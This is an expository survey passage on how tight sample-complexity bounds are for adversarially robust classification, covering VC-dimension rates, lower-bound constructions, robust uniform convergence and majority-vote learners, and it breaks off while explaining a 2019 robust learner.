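# How tight are sample-complexity bounds for robust learning and adversarial training?

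## What a sample-complexity bound says and when it is tight

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learning algorithm needs to reach a stated accuracy. Researchers in statistical learning theory have studied it since the 1970s, mostly for ordinary prediction, where new inputs come from the same source as the training data and nobody tampers with them. Robust learning adds an adversary who may slightly alter each new input after training, for instance by shifting every pixel of an image imperceptibly, and the classifier must still classify the input correctly.

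A sample-complexity bound limits how many examples a learner needs. To show that n examples are enough, one describes a learner and proves that it succeeds with n examples. To show that n examples are necessary, one has to prove that every method fails with fewer, including methods that nobody has thought of yet. The basic argument for this is short. Learning theorists call the bound tight when the number that suffices and the number that every method needs have the same order, although the two can still differ by a large constant factor.

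### The terms

Each input x has a label y, either 0 or 1. The learner receives n examples (x, y), drawn independently from a distribution it does not know, and outputs a classifier h. A perturbation map U assigns to each x the set U(x) of inputs that an adversary may substitute for it, often all points within some radius r of x. The robust error of h is the probability that, for a new example (x, y) from the same distribution, h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x). A classifier can therefore label every unperturbed input correctly and still have robust error 1. If U(x) contains only x, robust error equals ordinary error.

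*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) defines robust error by comparing h(z) with the label of x, as does most of the literature. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) instead compares h(z) with the true label of z. The two definitions differ whenever the true boundary runs through U(x). Under Gourdeau's definition, no non-trivial class of classifiers is learnable for all distributions, even if the adversary can flip only one input bit. This is because the distribution may never produce the neighbouring points on which the adversary will test the learner. A claim about robust sample complexity therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which label it uses.

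Practitioners mostly defend networks by adversarial training. For each training example, software searches for a perturbation that fools the current network, and the next update trains the network on the perturbed example. The idealised version, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), takes a fixed class H of classifiers and picks one with the fewest robust errors on the training set. This requires a perfect search over both the perturbations and H, which nobody can carry out for a large network. Plain empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the same rule with ordinary errors in place of robust ones.

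The richer H is, the more data a learner needs. The standard measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way, or "shatter". For example, suppose H is the set of intervals on a line, with label 1 inside and 0 outside. Two points have four possible labellings, and some interval produces each of them. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so d = 2. Half-planes shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so d = 3, and half-spaces in p dimensions have d = p + 1. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives this and many other examples. It also proves that, apart from trivial cases and under a mild technical condition, one sample size works for all distributions exactly when d is finite.

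A proper learner, such as RERM, must output a member of H, while an improper one may output anything, for instance a majority vote among members of H, which need not belong to H.

The last distinction is between realizable and agnostic assumptions about the data. In the realizable setting, some classifier in H has zero robust error, and the learner's robust error must be at most ε. The agnostic setting does not assume this, and the learner's robust error may exceed that of the best classifier in H by at most ε. The difference between these two errors is called the excess risk, and its meaning depends on which benchmark is used.

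### The rates without an adversary

For an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, the sample complexity is the smallest sample size n at which some learner reaches accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every distribution. The definition allows for failure because a random sample can be unrepresentative. Leslie Valiant introduced this criterion, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984.

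For ordinary error theorists know the answer up to a constant factor. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, give the current statement. For every class with at least three classifiers and finite VC dimension d, the order is

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting,
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

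These two rates are the benchmark for robust learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in September 2026 that robust learners can match both in the worst case over perturbation maps.

In these formulas, demanding more confidence adds few examples, while demanding more accuracy adds many, especially in the agnostic setting. Lowering the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million adds about 9 to a d of 1,000. At d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the rate is 100,000 examples in the realizable setting and 10 million in the agnostic setting. The rates differ because in the realizable setting a single mistake rules out a classifier, and a classifier with error above ε makes a mistake about once in 1/ε examples. In the agnostic setting every candidate makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare how often they occur. That is like telling a fair coin from one with a bias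 of ε, which takes about 1/ε² tosses.

*Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) gives a bound between these two. It shows that no learner can guarantee an expected excess error below order √(L(d − 1)/n), where L is the error of the best classifier in the class. A learner therefore needs at least order Ld/ε² examples to guarantee an expected excess error of ε. If the best classifier errs on 2 per cent of inputs, the example above gives 200,000 instead of 10 million.

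Assumptions about the labels can also change the exponent. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that contain no randomness but follow a rule outside the class H. If any two classifiers in H disagree on at most K points, the dependence on accuracy drops back to 1/ε, but the bound gains a factor that grows like the cube root of K. If no such K exists, as with half-spaces, the requirement stays at 1/ε², as Ben-David and Urner showed in 2014.

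### Why no learner can do better

An upper bound holds for one learner on all distributions, whereas a lower bound shows that every learner, given too few examples, fails on some distribution. Proving a lower bound therefore means constructing such a distribution. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) gives a simple construction for the realizable rate.

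Suppose H shatters a set of d points. One of them, the common point, has nearly all the probability, 1 − 8ε, and the remaining 8ε is spread evenly over the other d − 1, the rare points. The learner knows the common point's label, and a fair coin toss decides the label of each rare point. Since H shatters the set, some classifier in H fits whatever labels come up, so the problem is realizable.

The learner now draws n = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. On average (d − 1)/4 of them land on rare points, so when d is large the sample almost certainly misses at least half of the rare points. It contains no information about the labels of the missed points, because each label came from a separate coin toss. Any learner therefore gets half of them wrong on average. The missed points have total probability at least 4ε, so the average error is at least 2ε. The error cannot exceed 8ε, because only the rare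 points are in doubt. Together these bounds imply that the error exceeds ε with probability more than 1/7. Some fixed labelling must be at least as bad for this learner as the average over coin tosses, and on that labelling the learner fails with probability far above δ.

The theorem requires ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. The limit on ε only keeps 1 − 8ε from being negative. The limit on δ comes from small d, where the proof guarantees only a probability above 7 per cent that the sample misses enough points. The proof then takes a seventh of that probability, which gives the limit of 1 per cent.

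The argument does not depend on how the learner computes or what it outputs, so it covers improper learners and learners with unlimited computing power. It also applies unchanged to robust learning, because U(x) = {x} is one of the maps a robust learner must handle.

The log(1/δ) part of the rate has an even simpler proof, by Blumer and colleagues. It puts probability ε on a single point where two classifiers disagree and the rest on a point where they agree. A sample of size n misses the first point with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which stays above δ until n reaches roughly (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For the agnostic rate, Devroye and Lugosi keep the rare points and make their labels noisy, so that each label is 1 with probability 1/2 + c or 1/2 − c. The learner must see such a point about 1/c² times to know which label is more likely, and this adds the second factor of 1/ε.

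### The constants, with numbers

Take d = 1,000, which fits linear classifiers on 999 features, and ε = δ = 0.01. The published formulas then give the following.

| Formula | Source | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) | Blumer and colleagues | every learner needs at least | 456 |
| (d − 1)/(32ε) | Ehrenfeucht and colleagues | every learner needs at least | 3,122 |
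| (d − 1)/(12ε) | Devroye and Lugosi | every learner needs at least | 8,325 |
| (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) | Blumer and colleagues | enough for any ERM | about 8,275,000 |

(The upper bound is strictly the larger of the last formula and (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), but the latter comes to only about 3,060 here.)

The two bounds of 1989 differ by a factor of about 2,650. The logarithm, log₂ 1,300, contributes a factor of 10.3, and the constants contribute the remaining 256 (8 times 32). At this accuracy, the logarithm, which theorists worked on for decades, is therefore by far the smaller part of the gap. The constants got much less attention. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues say they made no serious attempt to optimise theirs, and the later improvement from 32 to 12 still leaves a factor of nearly 1,000 between the best lower bound in the table and the upper bound.

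Knowing more about the class can help more than either. Consider rules that are an AND of conditions on 1,000 yes/no features. Each feature can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, and their VC dimension is at least 1,000. For a finite class of |H| classifiers, a simple counting argument in Blumer and colleagues shows that (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ) examples are enough for any ERM. Here that is about 110,000 examples, a seventy-fifth of the number the general formula gives. The general formula gives a larger number because it has to hold for every class with the same d.

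### How the logarithm went away

Unlike a constant, however, the logarithm grows without limit as ε shrinks. It arises because ERM can choose badly among classifiers that fit the data equally well. Suppose there are 99 equally likely points, and H contains the classifier that labels all of them 0 plus the 99 classifiers that label exactly one point 1. The VC dimension is 1. Let the true label be 0 everywhere. A worst-case ERM rule can label an unseen point 1 until the sample has covered all 99 points, which keeps its error at 1/99, just above the target of 1 per cent. Covering all the points with 99 per cent confidence takes about 900 draws. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere until it sees a 1 makes no mistakes here. If the true label of one point is 1, that learner still needs only about 450 draws on this distribution.

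Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had shown that, for every VC dimension d, there are classes for which some ERMs need order (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues knew of this result, and their first open problem was whether every class has some learner that does better. Hanneke (2015) solved it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, building on work by Hans Simon from the same year. His learner uses a recursive scheme to select many heavily overlapping parts of the sample, trains an ERM on each, and takes a majority vote.

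Voting helps because a majority vote errs only where many voters err together. Suppose a classifier f errs on a region of probability e, and an ERM g trains on m examples that are independent of f. About em of those examples fall in that region, so g trains on examples where f fails. The probability that both err on a fresh input is then at most of order (d log(em/d) + log(1/δ))/m. If the error of f is already of order d/m, then log(em/d) is a constant, and the bound without this factor also applies to the vote.

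In *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, Larsen (2022) later proved the same rate for bagging, a 1996 heuristic that trains on random resamples of the data and takes a vote among the resulting classifiers. Bagging needs a number of subsamples only logarithmic in n, while Hanneke's scheme needs polynomially many. According to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), the best general bounds for a single ERM are still a logarithmic factor above the optimum, although this factor can be removed for certain kinds of rules.

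Hanneke's result determines the order of the sample complexity only up to a numerical constant, and the constant for a vote need not equal the old one for a single ERM. Dividing 8.3 million by 10.3 therefore does not give a valid new requirement of 800,000, and the better order alone does not guarantee a smaller number at ε = 0.01.

### Grades of tightness

A bound is tight up to constants when the upper and lower bounds differ by a fixed factor, as they have for the ordinary PAC rates since 2015. The factor may be 1,000, but it must be the same for all ε, all δ and all classes. Hanneke states this condition explicitly in his notation. It matters because a "constant" that depended on d could hide the entire effect of the class.

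Tight up to logarithms is a weaker standard, and it is what "near-optimal" generally means in a title. One logarithm was a factor of ten in the example, so a bound with an extra squared or cubed logarithm would be off by a factor of a hundred or a thousand and could still fairly be called near-optimal. For sharp bounds, the ratio tends to one. Only sharp bounds predict an actual error instead of a trend, and theorists obtain them by fixing a model of the data, such as a mixture of Gaussians.

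A bound can also be tight in one variable and loose in another. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had a bound of order (d/ε) log(1/δ) by 1994. Its dependence on ε is optimal, but it multiplies d by log(1/δ), whereas the optimal rate adds them.

### What a claim of optimality ranges over

Two bounds of the same order can mean different things because each has its own quantifiers ("for every" and "for some").

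A distribution-free bound covers every distribution, including the artificial one with the rare points, which need not resemble any data that a person would collect. That distribution also depends on ε. If it is built for ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000 and then kept fixed, a sample of 100,000 examples will contain nearly all the rare points, and a learner that memorises them will have an expected error of about one in 75,000. The lower bound at that sample size is about twenty times higher, and proving it requires a different distribution. Devroye and Lugosi point this out about their own results, where the bad distribution changes with the sample size n. The minimax rate, the error of the best learner on the worst distribution in a stated family, is therefore not the learning curve of any one problem. Narrowing the family can also make learning possible where it otherwise is not. Under the definition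 of robust error that rules out distribution-free learning, Gourdeau still obtains a learner for simple AND rules if nearby inputs must have similar probabilities and the adversary can flip only about log p of the p input bits.

In robust learning, a sample-complexity bound can also be worst-case over perturbation maps. The ordinary lower bound carries over because the possible maps include U(x) = {x}, which leaves the adversary powerless, so the bound holds for the worst map but not for every map. If U(x) is instead the whole input space, only a constant classifier can have zero robust error. The realizable setting then forces all labels to be equal, so one example is enough, whatever d is. Real perturbation sets lie between these extremes. Hanneke and Shaeiri state that for a fixed class and a fixed map, the sample complexity can be substantially smaller than their rate.

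It is also easy to mistake a lower bound that holds for some classes for one that holds for all. The lower bound (d − 1)/(32ε) holds for every class of VC dimension d ≥ 2. For noiseless labels, Ben-David and colleagues prove an upper bound for every class with given d and K, with leading term K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε up to logarithms, but their matching lower bound holds only for specially constructed classes. Their lower bound for all non-degenerate classes is smaller. So no one can improve the formula as a function of d and K, but a particular class may need far fewer examples than the formula suggests.

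A lower bound for ERM or for proper learners does not apply to a majority vote, as the history of the logarithm shows. An upper bound needs only one learner that achieves it, and that learner may be too slow to use. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the example of rules that are an OR of k ANDs over p yes/no features, with k fixed. The VC dimension is of order p, so order p/ε examples are enough in principle. The best efficient algorithm known in 1989 needed order pᵏ/ε examples and was improper, and finding a rule of the required form that fits the data is NP-hard. With p = 100 and k = 3, pᵏ/ε is 10,000 times p/ε.

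## Bounds for adversarial training from the complexity of the model class, and where they fail

Adversarial training looks for a network with few robust errors on the training set. Showing that the network will also make few robust errors on new inputs requires a further argument. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) observe in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every earlier guarantee they know of relies on uniform convergence. This argument works well for some classes, including linear classifiers, but they also give a very simple class on which both it and every proper learner fail.

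### From training error to true error

If a single classifier is chosen before the data are drawn, its robust error on the training set is an average of n yes/no outcomes. With n = 50,000, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, puts this error within 0.73 percentage points of the true robust error with 99 per cent confidence. The adversary does not change this calculation, because a robust mistake is still a yes/no outcome.

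RERM, however, picks its classifier after seeing the data, so it tends to pick one whose robust error is lower on the training set than on the true distribution. Uniform convergence at level ε limits this gap, because it means that training and true robust error differ by at most ε for every classifier in H at once. The true robust error of RERM's choice is then at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of h*, the best classifier in H, whose training error is at most its true robust error plus ε. RERM's excess risk relative to h* is therefore at most 2ε.

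For a finite class, this follows from a union bound. The chance that at least one of |H| classifiers has a misleading training error is at most |H| times the chance for one of them, so order log(|H|/δ)/ε² examples are enough. This number does not depend on the perturbation map, so the ordinary bounds for finite classes, such as the 110,000 examples for the AND rules, also hold for RERM.

For infinite classes, the bound can use the VC dimension of the robust loss class. This class contains, for each classifier h, the function that takes an example (x, y) and returns 1 if h misclassifies some point of U(x), and 0 otherwise. If its VC dimension is v, on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples give uniform convergence at level ε. Without an adversary v equals d, but with one it can be larger, so we need to bound v using what we know about H and U.

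### At most k perturbations per input

Suppose that U(x) never contains more than k points, and that the robust loss class shatters some set of m examples. From these m examples the adversary can produce at most km different inputs. Once we know how h labels these km inputs, we also know on which of the m examples it makes a robust mistake. Sauer's lemma, a standard counting result, says that a class of VC dimension d can label km points in at most (ekm/d)ᵈ ways. Shattering m examples takes 2ᵐ different patterns of mistakes, so

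2ᵐ ≤ (ekm/d)ᵈ.

The left side grows much faster in m than the right, so the inequality fails once m exceeds about 7.7d for k = 10, 15d for k = 1,000 and 26d for k = 1,000,000. In general, v is at most of order d log k for k ≥ 2.

*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) contains this argument with a cruder count of the labellings, which gives d log(dk). Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, had a much worse dependence on k because they counted the labellings separately for each of the k perturbations and multiplied the counts, as if a different classifier could label each one. Their bound on the VC dimension is 2k log₂(3k) times d, which is 98d for k = 10. The count above is smaller because a single h has to label all the perturbations. According to Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear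 Sample Complexity*, a 2022 version by Attias and his co-authors reached order d log(k)/ε, up to further logarithms, with a single run of RERM.

Even the logarithm of k can be large. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the adversary can change each value by up to 8, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² perturbed images, and log₂ k is about 12,600. The bound on v is then more than 12,000 times d. The count treats the perturbations as an arbitrary list of points, but they form a small box around the image, and for some classes the shape of that box matters a great deal.

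### Halfspaces

Linear classifiers are the clearest example. It is convenient to write their labels as −1 and +1. The classifier with weights w and offset b predicts the sign of w·x + b, and it is right about (x, y) if the margin y(w·x + b) is positive. An adversary who can move x by a distance of at most r, in some norm, can lower the margin by at most r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the size of the weights in the matching (dual) norm. The classifier therefore makes a robust mistake when

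y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖ ≤ 0.

For a given example, the left side is linear in w, b and s = r‖w‖, which together make p + 2 coefficients. A linear expression with p + 2 coefficients can shatter at most p + 2 examples. Here it can't shatter even that many, because on any p + 2 examples at least one pattern of mistakes would need a negative s, and r‖w‖ is never negative. So v is at most p + 1, the VC dimension of halfspaces without an adversary. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved in 2018 that an adversary does not increase the VC dimension, as Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) report in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*.

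RERM thus needs order (p + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in the agnostic setting, for any radius. If inputs can lie arbitrarily far apart, no learner can succeed with fewer. A set of p + 1 points that halfspaces shatter can be spread out until every labelling has a separating halfspace more than r away from all the points. The perturbations then can't change these halfspaces' predictions on the points, so the ordinary lower bound applies. So for halfspaces, uniform convergence gives the right number of examples up to a constant, and a proper learner attains it.

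For 3,072 pixel values and 50,000 images, the resulting bound on the gap between training and true robust error is of order √(3,073/50,000), or about 0.25 before constants, and it does not depend on the radius. Yin and colleagues object that such a result can't explain why robust accuracy generalizes worse than ordinary accuracy in experiments. They use a measure that depends on the size of the weights instead of their number.

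### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Each of the n training examples zᵢ gets an independent random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of the class on this sample is the expected value, over the random signs, of the largest average of σᵢf(zᵢ) over the examples that any function f in the class attains. For functions with values ±1, it is 0 if the class contains a single function and 1 if the class shatters the sample.

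Yin and colleagues quote a theorem that uses Rademacher complexity to bound the true loss. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a true average loss no greater than its training average plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the loss class plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). They also cite a lower bound from Koltchinskii and co-authors, which shows that the largest gap between true and training average loss in the class is at least of the order of the complexity. Rademacher complexity therefore gives the right order for uniform convergence itself, at least when it is much larger than the last term in the upper bound.

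The learner of Attias and colleagues plays a game against a simulated adversary, who keeps putting more weight on the perturbations that the current classifiers get wrong. It outputs a random mixture of the classifiers it trained along the way. Such mixtures have no higher Rademacher complexity than the classifiers themselves, because an average of functions can't fit a set of signs better than the best function among them. Uniform convergence over all the mixtures therefore needs no more examples than uniform convergence over the individual classifiers.

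### Linear classifiers when every coordinate can move

Now let the adversary add any amount between −r and r to each coordinate, and leave out the offset b for simplicity. A change of uⱼ in coordinate j alters the margin y(w·x) by ywⱼuⱼ. The worst choice is a full step of r in the direction that lowers the margin, which costs r|wⱼ|. The costs add up over the coordinates, so the worst-case margin is

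y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁,

where the 1-norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

The Rademacher complexity of these worst-case margins is the expected maximum, over w in the class, of w·a − r‖w‖₁s, where a is the average of σᵢyᵢxᵢ and s is the average of the random signs σᵢ. The expected maximum of w·a alone is the ordinary complexity. The second term can raise the maximum only if s is negative, and then by at most r|s| times the largest 1-norm in the class. Since s is as likely to be negative as positive and its average size is at most 1/√n, the expected increase is at most r/(2√n) times that largest 1-norm.

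The maximum 1-norm depends on how one limits the weights. If their Euclidean length (2-norm) is at most 1, the 1-norm can reach √p, which happens when all weights are equal. If the 1-norm itself is at most 1, no power of p appears. Yin and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds of this form, with an extra term of order r√p/√n for 2-norm-bounded weights and r/√n for 1-norm-bounded ones. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) gives explicit constants. The adversarial complexity is at most the ordinary complexity plus half the extra term, and at least the larger of the ordinary complexity and 1/(2√2) times the extra term. The two bounds therefore differ by a factor of at most about 2.4.

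For the 32-by-32 images, rescaled to pixel values between 0 and 1, a common choice of r is 8/255. With p = 3,072, n = 50,000 and weights of Euclidean length at most 1, r√p/√n is about 0.008. With the constants included, the extra term adds between 0.0027 and 0.0039.

These numbers are useful mainly when compared with the ordinary complexity. If the root mean square of the pixel values is 0.5, an image has a typical Euclidean length of about 28, and the ordinary complexity is between 0.09 and 0.12. The attack raises it by a few per cent, because the length of an image also grows like √p and the dimension cancels in the comparison. The ratio of the extra term to the ordinary one is roughly half the attack's Euclidean length r√p (here 1.74) divided by the length of a typical input, so the extra term becomes important only if the attack is about as large as the data. In this example the attack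 matters far more through the margins, from which it can subtract up to 1.74. It raises the training error directly but hardly changes the gap between training and true error.

With 1-norm-bounded weights the extra term is at most 0.00007, compared with an ordinary complexity of at most 0.019. Yin and colleagues conclude that limiting the 1-norm may improve robust generalisation, and their experiments with 1-norm penalties are consistent with this. But the numbers for the two classes are not directly comparable. Reducing equal weights of Euclidean length 1 to a 1-norm of 1 means dividing them by √p, or about 55, which also divides every margin by 55. The bound on the error rate contains the complexity divided by the classifier's margin on the training data, so most of the apparent gain disappears. The 1-norm limit helps if a few coordinates are enough to predict the label, because a classifier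 that uses only those coordinates can keep large margins with a small 1-norm.

Awasthi and colleagues extend the analysis to other attacks. If the adversary's perturbation has a t-norm of at most r and the weights have a q-norm of at most 1, the factor √p becomes

max(p^(1 − 1/t − 1/q), 1).

The dimension drops out when 1/t + 1/q is at least 1, for example when both norms are Euclidean. But a Euclidean ball that contains all the coordinatewise perturbations of size up to r has radius r√p, which brings back a factor of √p, so the absence of the dimension from the formula does not mean that a Euclidean adversary is weaker. The formula is more useful for choosing a penalty on the weights once the attack is known. Awasthi and colleagues recommend a q-norm with q between 1 and the dual exponent of t, and their lower bound shows that any larger q brings in a power of the dimension.

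### Networks

These papers prove less about neural networks. Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity of a feedforward network has a lower bound that depends explicitly on the input dimension, whereas the best-known ordinary bounds for networks depend only on the norms of the weight matrices and the data. Their upper bound covers networks with one hidden layer and a surrogate loss, a computable quantity that is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. This bound has no explicit dimension term if the first layer has a bounded 1-norm.

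A surrogate can be much larger than the loss it replaces, and Awasthi and colleagues warn that a bound on it may therefore be uninformative about the original loss. They bound the worst-case loss directly. For a single unit with the ReLU activation, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, they give both an upper and a lower bound. For networks with one hidden layer, they give only upper bounds. One holds for any activation that cannot change abruptly and depends on the input dimension, while the other depends on how many patterns of active units the perturbed training data can produce. Neither paper gives matching upper and lower bounds for a whole network, even one with a single hidden layer.

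### What is tight here

The two-sided result for linear classifiers determines the adversarial Rademacher complexity up to a factor of about 2.4. It therefore determines how far the training and true average margins can differ for the worst classifier in the class, but not how many examples a learner needs.

Both bounds depend only on the inputs, not the labels, so they are the same whether a single pixel determines the label or a coin toss does. A learner may need only a few examples in the first case, while no amount of data helps in the second. RERM also need not select the worst classifier in the class, and another learner might not depend on uniform convergence at all. A lower bound on the complexity of the loss class therefore limits only what one can prove through uniform convergence.

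Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, state that their sample-complexity bounds for robust classifiers match those for ordinary ones. They study classifiers whose output an attack can change by at most ζ, and use a training loss that is zero only if an example's margin is at least 2ζ. Their bound on the robust error is the average training loss, plus 2/ζ times the ordinary Rademacher complexity, plus a small term for confidence. Their bound on the ordinary error has the same training loss, but multiplies the Rademacher complexity by 1. For a strong adversary with ζ > 1, a version of the robust bound has the factor 2, and they conclude that the two sample complexities differ only by constants.

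This compares two upper bounds, and the quantities they bound may differ by much more than the bounds do. The bound for ordinary error is also looser than necessary, because it penalizes margins below 2ζ even though there is no adversary. Bertolace and colleagues note that the term with 2/ζ grows without limit as ζ shrinks. But the adversary gets weaker as ζ shrinks, and at ζ = 0 the problem is ordinary learning, so the bound can be a valid guarantee but can't measure how much harder robustness makes learning. Showing that robustness makes learning harder by at most a constant factor requires an upper bound for robust learning and a lower bound for ordinary learning, both for the same class and the same notion of accuracy.

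### A class that no proper learner can learn

In the cases so far, the robust loss class has been at most moderately richer than H, but Montasser and colleagues show that it can be infinitely richer. Their example uses a standard adversary, where inputs are points in space and U(x) is the ball of fixed radius around x. All the difficulty comes from the class H, which they build in three steps.

The construction starts with m points x₁, …, xₘ so far apart that their balls do not overlap. Each subset B of these points has its own classifier h_B, which labels one point in the ball around each point of B as 0 and everything else as 1. The points labelled 0 are called the holes of h_B. They are chosen so that none is one of the centres x₁, …, xₘ and no two classifiers share a hole, which is possible because each ball contains infinitely many points.

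Let the true label be 1 everywhere. Every h_B then classifies all the unperturbed points correctly. But an adversary who starts at a point of B can move to the hole next to it, so h_B makes robust mistakes exactly on B. Since B can be any subset, the robust loss class shatters all m points. The VC dimension of the classifiers themselves, however, is at most 1. To shatter two points, a class needs at least two classifiers that label the first point 0, one for each label of the second. Here at most one classifier labels any given point 0. So v can be arbitrarily large while d stays at 1.

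A large v alone does not prove that learning fails, because uniform convergence is sufficient for learning but not necessary. To make the learner's choice hard, the next step uses 3n points instead of m and keeps only the classifiers with holes near exactly n of them. The data distribution is uniform over 2n of these points, chosen at random, all with label 1. The problem is realizable because one classifier in the class has its holes near the n left-out points, so its robust error is 0.

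A proper learner now sees n examples and must output some h_B with n holes. It should keep the holes away from the points it has seen. But the sample contains at most n different points, so at least n of the 2n points that can occur remain unseen, and the learner can't distinguish them from the n points that never occur. Each unseen point belongs to the distribution with probability at least 1/2, so on average at least n/2 of the learner's holes lie next to points that do occur. Each such point has probability 1/(2n), so the expected robust error is at least 1/4. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the robust error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. As in the ordinary lower bound, some fixed choice of the 2n points must be at least as bad for this learner as the average.

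This class depends on n, so the last step combines the classes for n = 1, 2, 3, … into one. Each n gets its own block of 3n points, again with balls that do not overlap, and its own classifiers. A classifier from one block labels all the centres in every other block 0, so it is wrong there even without an attack and can't help the learner. Montasser and colleagues check the possible pairs of points and find that at least one of the four labellings is always missing. For example, no classifier labels two centres in different blocks both 1. The VC dimension of the combined class is therefore still at most 1.

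For every n, a proper learner with n examples fails on some distribution from block n. The sample complexity of proper learning is therefore infinite, even though H contains a classifier with zero robust error for each of these distributions. RERM fails despite achieving zero robust error on the training set every time. Minimising a smoother loss, penalising the weights, stopping early or using unlimited computing power does not help as long as the learned classifier belongs to H. This cannot happen in ordinary PAC learning, where ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension.

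### How much the counterexample covers

As in the ordinary lower bound, the bad distribution changes with n. Each distribution has only 2n possible inputs, and once a sample contains them all, RERM is guaranteed to find a classifier with zero robust error.

The class is also artificial, since its classifiers are wrong only at isolated points that an adversary has to hit exactly. Halfspaces have no such isolated errors, and for them RERM is as good as any learner up to a constant. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether the gap between proper and improper learners exists for neural networks of a specific architecture. Strictly speaking, the gap can't be infinite for a network on a computer, because a network with a million 32-bit weights belongs to a finite class with at most 2^(32 million) members. By the bound for finite classes, about 2.2 billion examples are enough for RERM at ε =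 δ = 0.01 in the realizable setting, whatever the perturbation map.

That helps little in practice, and the finite version of the counterexample shows that one can't improve such bounds in general. With 3n points and n holes per classifier, the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers is about 1.9n. A proper learner, which must choose a classifier from H, can therefore fail with about half of ln|H| examples, even though the VC dimension is 1. The same construction explains the factor log k. If U(x) contains only x and the holes near it, then for n = 10 each point has about 10 million perturbations, and ten examples are not enough. For some classes of VC dimension 1, a proper learner needs at least order log k examples, so better counting can't remove the logarithm from the bound d log k for proper learners.

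An improper learner can avoid this problem in the example by taking a majority vote of any three classifiers from the right block. No two classifiers share a hole, so the vote assigns the label 1 to every point in that block's balls and has zero robust error, though it is not in H. Montasser and colleagues built their 2019 improper learner on majority votes of RERMs, as did Montasser in 2026 and Hanneke and Shaeiri a month later.

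## A robust learner that matches the ordinary rate

Majority votes of RERMs avoid the failure of proper learners, but until 2026 nobody knew how many examples they need. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues proved that one such vote succeeds with about d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d* is the dual VC dimension of H and can be exponentially larger than d. The best lower bound in terms of d was the one for ordinary learning, of order d/ε. Two preprints from August and September 2026 closed this gap by showing that order d/ε examples are enough.

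### The dual VC dimension

The dual VC dimension d* is the VC dimension with points and classifiers swapped. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H for which every pattern of labels occurs at some point. For intervals on a line, d* is 2. If two intervals partly overlap, some points lie in both, some in only the first, some in only the second, and some in neither, so all four patterns occur. Three intervals have six endpoints, which divide the line into at most seven pieces, too few for the eight possible patterns.

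Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that d* is at most 2^(d + 1) − 1. Suppose instead that every pattern of labels occurred on some set of 2^(d + 1) classifiers, and name each classifier with a different string of d + 1 bits. For each position in the string, there would be a point that every classifier labels with its own bit at that position. The classifiers would produce all 2^(d + 1) labellings of these d + 1 points, so H would shatter them, which contradicts the definition of d.

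Some classes reach this limit. Montasser describes one in which, at every point, all but at most 2^d − 1 classifiers agree, and every set of exceptions up to that size occurs with either label. Any labeling of 2^(d + 1) − 1 classifiers has a minority of at most 2^d − 1, so some point produces it. But to shatter d + 1 points, H would need 2^(d + 1) classifiers that split evenly at each point, which requires 2^d exceptions, one more than any point has. With d = 10, the dual dimension of this class is 2,047. Many natural classes have a much smaller dual dimension. According to Montasser, it equals d for halfspaces and is polynomial in d for feedforward networks whose units only switch on or off.

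### Where the factor d* came from

The 2019 learner looks for a majority vote that makes no robust errors on the training set and depends on few training examples. It first runs RERM on every training subset of a fixed size of order d. Each resulting classifier labels every perturbed input, and the learner keeps only one input for each distinct list of labels. Sauer's lemma, applied with points and classifiers swapped, limits the number of lists to about (e²n/d)^(d·d*), so the learner keeps finitely many inputs even if the set of perturbations is infinite.

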